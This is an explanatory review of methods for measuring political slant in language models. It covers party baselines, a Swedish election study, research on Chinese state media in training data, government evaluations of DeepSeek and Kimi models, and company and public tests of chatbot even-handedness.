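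The researchers describe the models as centre-left in all three countries. In the Netherlands, though, the models scored roughly 4 to 6 on the economic scale, around its midpoint. They call this centre-left because left-of-centre Dutch parties fall in the same range. The models also scored 5 to 6 on the GAL-TAN scale, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. A reader who took 5 as the centre would call these models moderate.

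The method may also pull models towards the middle. The formula comes from only 9 to 15 parties per country, which vote in consistent patterns. A model that voted almost at random would resemble none of them, and the formula would be unlikely to put it at either extreme. A position near the centre can therefore reflect moderate views or incoherent ones. Reporting how well each model's votes fit its estimated position would help distinguish the two.

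Legislators' own answers to a questionnaire can serve as a baseline without experts. Barmettler compared 66 models' answers with those of 184 Swiss members of parliament and found that all the models were to the left of the members' average. But 58 of these members belong to the Swiss People's Party, the furthest right of the six main parties. An average that gave each party equal weight would probably be further left and closer to the models. The parties nearest to the models' average were the Green Liberals and The Centre, neither of which is usually considered left-wing in Switzerland.

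Researchers have begun to use language models in place of experts too, and Rovny and colleagues note that they still check the results against the Chapel Hill survey. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes one approach, in which a model sees the names of two parties and decides which is more right-wing. A Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a scale:

P(A is further right than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

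Here a and b are the two parties' positions. Only the difference between them matters, so adding the same number to every position doesn't change the result. The method can therefore rank the parties but can't identify a centre.

When a model scores each party directly, the zero point can still be wrong. The subtitle of *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) summarizes the problem as "Language Models Order Party Positions They Cannot Place". *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) also warns that a method may rank parties well "while still carrying a constant offset", so it reports several measures of agreement with the Chapel Hill experts, including the average signed difference, the average absolute difference and the rank correlation. The same measures would have made the court comparison more informative.

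A single left-right scale may not be enough either. Rovny and colleagues find that by 2024, a European party's position on economics barely predicted its position on European integration. Favouring closer integration therefore does not make a model left-wing, though it does distinguish the model from most radical-right parties.

### Experts on parties and experts on facts

Experts who rate a party's position are supposed to describe its policies, not judge whether the party is right, so a socialist and a conservative can agree on a rating. The ratings therefore can't show that a text is accurate or fair. The experts' own politics may still affect their answers. De la Cerda and colleagues cite a reanalysis of an older expert survey in which almost 16% of the experts showed an ideological bias.

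A panel of climate scientists or economists can answer factual questions, such as whether human activity is warming the planet or whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, so expert opinion can serve as a standard of accuracy on them. If the claim that humans cause climate change is more common in a corpus than among the public, moving the corpus towards public opinion would make it less accurate.

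As in the carbon-tax example, economists have authority on a policy's effects but not on whether its costs are fair. The views of voters or parties are a more suitable baseline for fairness, and a single score for the whole topic would mix the two questions. When economists disagree, the panel's split is the best summary of what they know.

### Six models in a Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, ChatGPT's current model and Grok 4.3. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each prompt had a neutral, a positive and a negative version. The models received 148,302 prompts in total.

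Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a scale from +2 (entirely in favour of the proposal) to −2 (entirely against it), with 0 for balanced text. Human coders have not yet finished checking these labels. The parties' positions came from voting-advice websites, which match users with parties. These websites had answers from all eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. For each model and party, the researchers averaged the absolute difference between the model's position and the party's, using only the neutral prompts.

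All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the main party of the left, at average distances of 1.45 to 1.52. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no model remained significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents the result as good news about every model except Grok.

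Two features of the measurement push models' scores towards the middle. The first is that the parties' scale has no zero. The websites record a party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so perfectly balanced text can't match any party. A model that wrote only balanced text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest opinions. All the published distances are within that range.

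When a model leans only slightly, measuring distance can place it closer to a party on the opposite side. Suppose that on every issue one party is at +2, another is at −1 and a model is at +0.4. The model is always on the same side as the first party, but it is 1.6 points from that party and only 1.4 from the other. This matters most for ChatGPT's model, which produced mainly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Comparing only the direction of each position, and reporting balanced text separately, would avoid the problem.

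The other feature is that the models tend to write in favour of whatever the prompt proposes. No model wrote mostly negative text about any proposal under a neutral prompt. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first is a progressive cause and the second a conservative one. A model that writes in favour of left-wing and right-wing proposals alike will look centrist. Bruinsma and colleagues recognise that the wording and choice of proposals may explain the lack of negative text. Rewording half of the proposals as their opposites would show how large this effect is.

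### The contrast with American findings

Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their result with IssueBench, a similar study of American politics in which every model leaned towards the Democrats. They suggest that political context explains the difference, since Sweden is generally to the left of the United States. If so, the same text could be left-leaning in one country and centrist in the other. For example, on an invented common scale from 0 to 10, a model at 4.5 would be one point to the left of the midpoint between the two American parties if that midpoint were 5.5, but at the midpoint of the Swedish parties if theirs were 4.5.

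The number of parties also matters. When there are only two, a model that leans at all is closer to one of them, and there is no centre party for it to resemble. The Swedish distances allow a rough test. The table gives the distances for the Social Democrats and the Moderates, who lead the right-wing bloc, and then the average distance for the four parties on each side of the 2022–26 parliament. Lower numbers mean closer positions.

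| Model | Social Democrats | Moderates | Four opposition parties | Government parties and Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| Gemini | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Mistral | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| ChatGPT | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| Grok | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.58 |

If these were the only two parties in Sweden, five of the models would be closer to the one on the left and Grok would be almost exactly between them. Someone could then report that most chatbots lean left in Sweden too. The gaps are small and not statistically significant, so "near the middle" is a reasonable description, but it depends partly on comparing the models with eight parties.

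Grok's reputation as the exception also depends on the baseline. It differed most from the other models and was more conservative than they were on migration, crime and gender. But it was the most centrist of the six models when measured only by its distances from the Social Democrats and the Moderates.

The choice of parties probably explains much of the contrast between the two countries, though nobody can yet say how much. The studies also differ in their models, languages and proposals, and some of the Swedish proposals, such as adopting the euro, have no American equivalent. A better comparison would prompt the same models in both languages with proposals that both countries debate, such as a wealth tax or more nuclear power, and score every text against both countries' parties. If the English and Swedish texts were similar but their scores depended on which country's parties were used,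 the baseline would explain the difference.

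## Matched comparison texts: Chinese state media in training data

Scoring the same Swedish and English texts against both countries' parties would hold everything fixed except the baseline. A matched comparison does something similar with a reference corpus, which the researcher chooses to share the measured text's topic, date, genre and language, so that fewer other differences remain. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper in Nature, studied how Chinese state media affects AI models, and they changed the baseline with each question:

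| Question | What they measured | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How much state text does a training corpus contain? | Chinese web pages that share wording with state media | Pages from Wikipedia and Baidu |
| Is the shared wording political? | Pages about leaders and institutions | Pages about football and the weather |
| Have commercial models memorised it? | Phrases typical of state media | Common phrases from other web pages |
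| Does training on it change a model? | Llama 2 after training on scripted news | Untouched Llama 2, and copies trained on other Chinese text |
| Do commercial models lean the same way? | Answers to prompts in Chinese | Answers to the same prompts in English |
| Does this happen outside China? | Countries with little press freedom | Countries with more |

In the study, "state-coordinated media" combines two collections. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research traced to scripts written by the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

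### Forty-one times Wikipedia

The corpus was the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl. Waight and colleagues listed the five-word sequences in every document and compared the lists using cosine similarity, with 0.2 as the cutoff for a match. Two documents that each contain 100 different sequences reach that cutoff if they share 20. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

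About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Most of them share some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and only 12% came from a known government or news website. The 1.64% therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread rather than slant, since a page can quote an official slogan to mock it.

To show that 1.64% is a lot, the researchers compare it with the shares of familiar websites:

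| Compared with | Share of Chinese documents | State-coordinated text is |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on Wikipedia's site | 0.04% | 41 times as common |
| Pages on Baidu's sites | about 0.10% | 16 times as common |
| Pages that share text with Wikipedia | 0.13% | about 12 times as common |
| Pages on government and court sites | 1.65% | equally common |

All four comparisons describe the same 3.1 million documents. The first multiple is large mainly because Wikipedia's site supplies only about four documents in every 10,000. If it supplied two, the multiple would be 82 with the same amount of state media. The researchers use Wikipedia only to compare size, so its claim to neutrality doesn't matter here.

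The first row also treats copied text inconsistently. A state article copied onto a blog counts as state-coordinated text, but a Wikipedia article copied onto the same blog doesn't count as Wikipedia. The third row includes copies of both and uses collections of similar size, so 12 is the fairer multiple.

The website shares also cover only part of the corpus. According to the study's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, two of CulturaX's five sources lack reliable web addresses, so the shares are based on 141.1 million documents, while the 1.64% is based on all 189.5 million. If Wikipedia supplied 0.1% of the excluded documents, its overall share would be about 0.055%, and the multiple would fall from 41 to 30. The true multiple could also be higher than 41, because the source with the most state-coordinated text (2.1%) is one of the three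 included.

### Football and the weather

If matches came only from stock phrases common to all formal Chinese, they would turn up on any subject. Waight and colleagues therefore checked two placebo topics, football and the weather, where they expected no effect. Chinese authorities tightly control news about leaders and political meetings, but have little reason to script reports on the placebo topics. Pages mentioning football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The rate for pages mentioning leaders and institutions ranged from 3.3% to 24%, and was highest for plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

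This is good evidence that the matches concern politics, but genre may explain part of the gap. A page about a Central Committee plenum is probably a news report or an official document, while a page about football may be a forum thread. Formal writing on a subject that the state doesn't script, such as company reports, would make a stricter placebo.

A placebo topic also has to suit the text under study. The researchers repeated the search with transcripts of state television news and articles from Xinhua, the state news agency. This time, pages about football and weather matched more often than before. Xinhua also reports on sport and weather, so the expected effect for those topics was no longer zero.

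The test for memorisation needed a different control because nobody outside the companies can search the training data of commercial models. When the researchers gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, the models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost exactly. The rates were no higher for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. That is a demanding baseline, since many of the common phrases were legal disclaimers that websites copy from one another. The result suggests that the models had seen a good deal of state-coordinated text, but it doesn't show what effect the text had on them.

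### Three Chinese corpora and an untouched model

To measure the effect, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, additional pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They did this separately with three corpora:

- news that the government had scripted;
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles on topic, year and length;
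- a sample of other CulturaX documents, matched on length only, with state-coordinated text removed.

Every version then received the same training in English to follow instructions. The researchers asked each one, in Chinese, 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China's government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

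Compared with the untouched model alone, this looks like an effect of 30 points from government scripts. But all three corpora made the model more favourable, including the one with no state-coordinated text. Some of the change must come from things the corpora have in common, such as being in Chinese. The invented figures below show how much the choice of baseline could matter:

| Training corpus | More favourable than untouched model | Scripted news minus this corpus |
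|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | +30 points |
| Other web pages | 60% | +20 points |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | 70% | +10 points |
| Scripted news | 80% | |

In this example, the 30 points are the effect of training on scripted news at all. The 20 points are the effect of training on scripted news instead of ordinary Chinese web pages, and the 10 points are the effect of scripting on news that the state already controls. The last comparison is the best support for the claim about scripting, because topic and date can't explain the 10-point difference.

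The experiment has no corpus of independent Chinese-language news, such as news from Taiwan. Both news corpora come from state-controlled media, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect of state control. The web pages are an imperfect substitute for independent news because they differ in genre and censorship has shaped them too. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of scripting better than the effect of state control.

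A percentage of wins also doesn't measure how much the answers changed. A model that became slightly more favourable on every question would score 100%. The published examples suggest the changes were substantial. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

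Like You and colleagues' fine-tuning, this training came at the end, which may exaggerate its effect. The researchers found similar results with Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

### An earlier case in image models

Matching had already shrunk an apparent effect in research on gender. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written prompts into pictures. For 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in its pictures, G, with the share in its training images, T:

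amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive value means that the model's pictures are further from an equal split than its training data. Engineers were 25% female in the training images and 10% female in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points from an equal split, so the value is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

But many training captions mention gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. Among images of mechanics, 68% of captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% for men. The researchers' prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender. Among engineer captions without gender words, 10% of the images showed women, the same as in the model's output, so the 15-point difference disappears.

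| Training captions compared with the prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Prompts identical to the captions | 0.68 points |

The last figure is partly explained by gender words in the prompts, since a model prompted with "female mechanic" will draw a woman. When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions without gender words as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points, so most of the original 12.57 points still came from comparing two different kinds of text. Political studies have the same problem when they compare a model's answers to short, neutral questions with opinionated articles from its training data.

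### Controlled and independent state media

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from two open web corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They used the State Media Monitor database to separate government-controlled outlets from editorially independent ones such as the BBC. The dataset therefore lets researchers compare state media with different degrees of independence.

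In the English corpus, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds as if government-controlled text has flooded the web. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives a different picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
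| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the corpus rose only slightly, while independent outlets almost vanished. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since 2024 mainly to publishers blocking web crawlers. The right figure for the balance within state media is 93%, while 0.18% is closer to how much controlled state media a model is trained on, although the researchers suggest that a share of news pages would be more appropriate than a share of all pages.

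The labels affect the trend too. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and that year the database reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. "Controlled" also doesn't indicate a political direction, since the category now includes both Voice of America and Russian state outlets.

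The comparison is also not matched. In most of the countries with the most state media, that media is either all controlled or all independent, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing Russia, Turkey and Vietnam with Germany, France and Australia.

State media supplies 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues reported. The corpora differ, but the counting method probably matters more, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. A developer who removed those websites from a training corpus would leave most of the copied text in.

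An equal split is a poor baseline when one side publishes far more than the other. Li and colleagues compared English-language articles from controlled outlets in Russia (215,984 articles) and Ukraine (4,066). Ukrainian outlets supplied less than 2% of the articles but 21% of the statements about the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body, so they gave it far more attention than their share of articles would predict. A comparison with an equal split would show only that Russian outlets dominated the topic.

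In another test, four older models looked up articles before answering questions about disputed territories. The researchers measured factuality as agreement between a model's English answer and Wikipedia. Looking up state media articles lowered this score in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while looking up Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. The Wikipedia result is partly circular because the researchers also scored the answers against Wikipedia.

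### English as the baseline language

Nobody can retrain a commercial model without Chinese state media, so Waight and colleagues used its English answers to approximate how it would have answered without that influence. They reasoned that a model draws more on Chinese training text when it answers in Chinese. Because English text dominates most training corpora, they considered the English answers a reasonable counterfactual.

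The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which was which. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. These questions serve as a control, showing that the Chinese answers aren't more favourable about everything. *Model Audit*, another companion page, reports a difference in the same direction for nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using AI judges.

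The gap could come from either language. English-language writing about China has its own slant, and a model whose answers were neutral in Chinese but hostile in English would produce the same gap. In the Llama experiment, training on Chinese documents also affected answers in English, though less than answers in Chinese or in languages with similar writing systems, so using English as the baseline may understate the effect.

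Comparing a model's Chinese answers with its English ones can understate a slant that both share. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the Chinese answer was more favourable in only 59% of comparisons about China. *Model Audit* attributes this small gap to the model's English answers, which are already strongly pro-China. When the researchers compared models directly with one another, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China in both languages.

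The gap can also be reversed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model was 40 percentage points more biased in English than in Chinese on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. The paper suggests, as one speculative explanation, that the model was deliberately trained for foreign audiences. Treating the English answers as neutral would make the Chinese ones look biased against Beijing.

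### Thirty-seven countries

People may also write more warmly about their own country, with or without state control. To test this, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models about each country in that language and in English, then compared the results with the country's press-freedom score. If ordinary national pride explained the Chinese result, answers in the national language should be more favourable than the English ones everywhere. They were more favourable mainly where the press was less free. In the freest countries, they were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so.

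As a placebo test, the researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern didn't appear for either country, so a general tendency towards warmer answers in certain languages can't explain it.

This comparison can work even if English answers are slanted, provided their slant doesn't vary with a country's press freedom. It may well vary, because English-language journalists often criticise authoritarian governments. Suppose answers in the national language score +1 both for a country with a free press and for one without, while English answers score +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The gap between the languages is then zero for the first country and two points for the second, entirely because of the English answers.

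Repeating the test with other baseline languages partly addresses this. The pattern held with Spanish, and with Chinese for three of the four models, though this check used only 30% of the prompts. The Chinese baseline is more useful because Chinese-language media are less likely to share the English-language press's criticisms. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the 37-country result is still a correlation. Countries with a free press also differ from the others in wealth and in how much they publish online. The 37-country result supports their explanation mainly in combination with the Llama experiment.

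### Every language has its own neutral point

In *Clash of Languages* (November 2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues tried to measure neutrality without choosing a baseline language. They had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request. They trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against, then used it to place the passages from the neutral request on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). The average position of those passages is the neutral point.

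The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, the topic for 26% and the model for 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language leaned the same way on every topic. Researchers therefore can't correct for using English by subtracting a constant, because a correction that works for immigration may be wrong for climate change.

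These percentages cover only the systematic variation, which was 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between passages within the same combination, mostly because of how the researchers worded the prompts. Language therefore explained about 7% of the total variation, and the model between 1% and 2%. With only one prompt per language, researchers could easily mistake a quirk of wording for an effect of language. All the models also received the same translated prompts, so some of the language effect may come from the translations.

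Using each model's own arguments as the baseline also has a drawback. The neutral point can move because a model argues one side less forcefully, even if its neutral writing stays the same. Suppose that on some common scale a model's English arguments score +10 in favour and −10 against, and its neutral text scores 0, halfway between them. In another language, its arguments against score only −4, while the other scores stay the same. The midpoint is now +3, so the neutral text appears to lean against, at (0 − 3) / 7 = −0.43. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore present the neutral point as a measure of consistency and don't interpret it as left or right.

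### How CAISI defined a Chinese state narrative

The US government has tested Chinese models against a written list instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in an evaluation released in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP [Chinese Communist Party] narratives" as the American models. That ratio doesn't show how common the narratives were, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one dataset.

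Under that definition, a statement has to be both a position of the party, which is a descriptive question, and inaccurate or misleading, which is a normative one. Accuracy is fairly easy to check for a death toll, but harder for a claim about who has the better right to a territory.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. This definition no longer mentions accuracy. The evaluation followed the earlier method, so the talking points may all still be misleading. But if the list included true statements, an accurate model would score above zero.

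NIST also labels the score a measure of censorship, but a single number doesn't distinguish a model that refuses to discuss a protest from one that repeats the official account of it. Readers also can't use the two reports to see whether Chinese models are changing, because CAISI expanded the questions and the list of narratives between reports and warns that the scores aren't directly comparable.

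Both evaluations cover only one government's narratives. That fits CAISI's assignment to examine Chinese models for foreign influence, but it means a low score is not evidence of general neutrality. An American model could repeat misleading claims by the US government and still score zero. Running the same test with a list of such claims would show whether each country's models favour their own government.

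Researchers can avoid writing a list by comparing models only with one another, as in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 differed from the baseline models in all ten categories, but a version hosted by Amazon did not. The paper notes that its baseline models are mostly Western and that different baselines could change the result. If the baselines had been Chinese models, the Amazon-hosted version might have stood out instead.

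## Reference answers, mirrored prompts and user ratings in chatbot evaluations

CAISI checks models against a list of one government's narratives. AI companies want to know whether their chatbots are slanted on any political subject, and no existing text shows how a chatbot should answer on every subject. OpenAI therefore wrote its own examples of good answers, while Anthropic compares a model's answers with one another. Academics and journalists have tested the same companies' models against other baselines, with very different results.

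### OpenAI's reference answers

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five run from emotionally charged liberal wording, through a neutral question, to charged conservative wording. On immigration, one end is a complaint about "racist border militarization" and the other asks why the military isn't stopping an invasion. GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models under test, graded each answer from 0 (perfectly objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

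- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's stance with charged language;
- giving a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI also wrote a reference answer to each question and used these answers to develop the grading rules and check the grader. The reference answers themselves don't score zero, which the company attributes to a strict rubric. The scale therefore has two possible baselines, zero and the reference answers' score.

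How large an improvement looks depends on whether bias scores are measured from zero or from the score of the reference answers. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its older ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score fell from 0.10 to 0.07 and the reference answers score 0.04. The score itself fell by 30%, but its distance from the reference answers fell by half, from 0.06 to 0.03.

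The score also doesn't show the direction of slant, so a model that inflamed only liberal users could score the same as one that inflamed only conservatives. OpenAI does report that charged liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones. This difference may come from the models, but the two sets of prompts aren't mirror images, and the liberal ones may be more extreme. The prompts are in US English. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same five faults matter elsewhere, though a model's neutral point can shift with the language of the prompt.

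Based on real conversations, OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses concern recipes, code and homework, so the figure depends heavily on how seldom people discuss politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of the total would be 1% of the political ones, or 10% if only 0.1% were political. Even the reference answers score above zero, so the estimate must use a cutoff above zero, and a higher cutoff would produce a lower figure.

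### Anthropic's mirrored prompts

Anthropic's November 2025 test has 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and to record refusals and mentions of opposing views separately.

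A mirrored-prompt test needs no outside corpus, because the answer to one side serves as the baseline for the other. It is also easy to repeat, and Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so on newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, using GPT-5.5 as the grader.

| Developer | Anthropic, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
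| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66% | |

Anthropic checked whether its own model had graded fairly by repeating part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. These figures overstate the graders' consistency because some agreement happens by chance. If each grader passes 90% of pairs, about the average score in 2025, they will agree on 82% by chance, so 92% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.56.

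In an appendix on 250 prompts, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive argument, whereas Claude failed such pairs. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on Claude's stricter standard for equal treatment.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Phan and colleagues report 90% for Opus 4.7, the same model, so the version can't explain the gap. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, standing instructions that include being even-handed on politics. Phan and colleagues apparently left it out, which may explain the difference.

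Differences in set-up may also explain some of Grok's fall from 96% to 53%. Anthropic had tested Grok 4 with reasoning on and with xAI's system prompt. On Phan and colleagues' own mirrored test, which compares answers about counterparts such as socialism and capitalism, Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 had similar average scores of 50.5% and 48.4%. The two tests use different requests, however, so a real change between versions is still possible.

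Anthropic's later system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, mostly compare each model with an earlier one. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8 as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, and calls Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on bias and integrity. These baselines are relative, so two models could be "comparable" even if both leaned the same way.

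### Equal treatment without equal accuracy

Suppose one user asks for evidence that human activity is warming the planet, and another asks for evidence that it isn't. A model could pass a mirrored-prompt test by writing both users equally long, confident and well-sourced essays, but it would mislead the second user. Helping the first user and correcting the second would be more accurate, but the model might then fail the test for treating them differently.

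A model can also be wrong equally often on both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. If those errors hurt both parties equally, mirrored prompts wouldn't reveal them.

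Mirrored prompts are also a fair test only if the two subjects deserve the same treatment. Phan and colleagues' 50 pairs reasonably match Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, but they also match systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the prompts ask a model to argue that each is good. Many people would defend rugged individualism, but hardly anyone defends systemic racism under that name, so an honest writer would produce two very different essays.

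A model can achieve symmetry by being equally unhelpful to everyone, so Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately from balance in tone and framing. When they gave Opus 4.7 Anthropic's even-handedness instructions, its balance rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

### What Americans of both parties perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, count a chatbot's answer as neutral if the people rating it see no lean towards either party. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, or 18 each.

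Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. This agreement is the study's main strength, because when both groups place a model to the left of neutral, changing the mix of Democrats and Republicans in the sample alters the size of the slant but can't reverse it. Most other baselines for chatbots lack this protection.

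People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and xAI's as the second most, while Google's and DeepSeek's were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Harrison adds that people saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. That ratio is unstable because the slant in its denominator, Google's, may be zero.

Perceived neutrality also doesn't measure accuracy, since, as Hall acknowledges, users may find a false answer neutral or a true one slanted. The questions reduce this problem by focusing on value judgements, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, on which people can disagree even when they agree on the facts.

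The raters also responded to tone. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "careful", and people judged them less biased and of higher quality. Phan and colleagues treat calling something "a complex and sensitive issue" as a manipulation technique if a model does it for only one side, and as unhelpful if the model does it instead of answering. A company that trained its model only on user ratings could produce a model that hedges about everything.

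### Thirty questions in thirty words

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six newer models with the same researchers' questions. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, and the Post treated answers with both as balanced.

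The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gab, a right-wing social media company, advertises Arya as conservative.

The word limit and the choice of questions both greatly affect the results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test on two of the models and removes the constraints one at a time. The table gives the share of left-only answers.

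| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Under the Post's conditions, the replication got results similar to the Post's, including 38.0% for Claude. Part of the system prompt's effect may come from an instruction not to title "the essay", because essays usually argue for one side. However, the evidence for this is within the margin of error.

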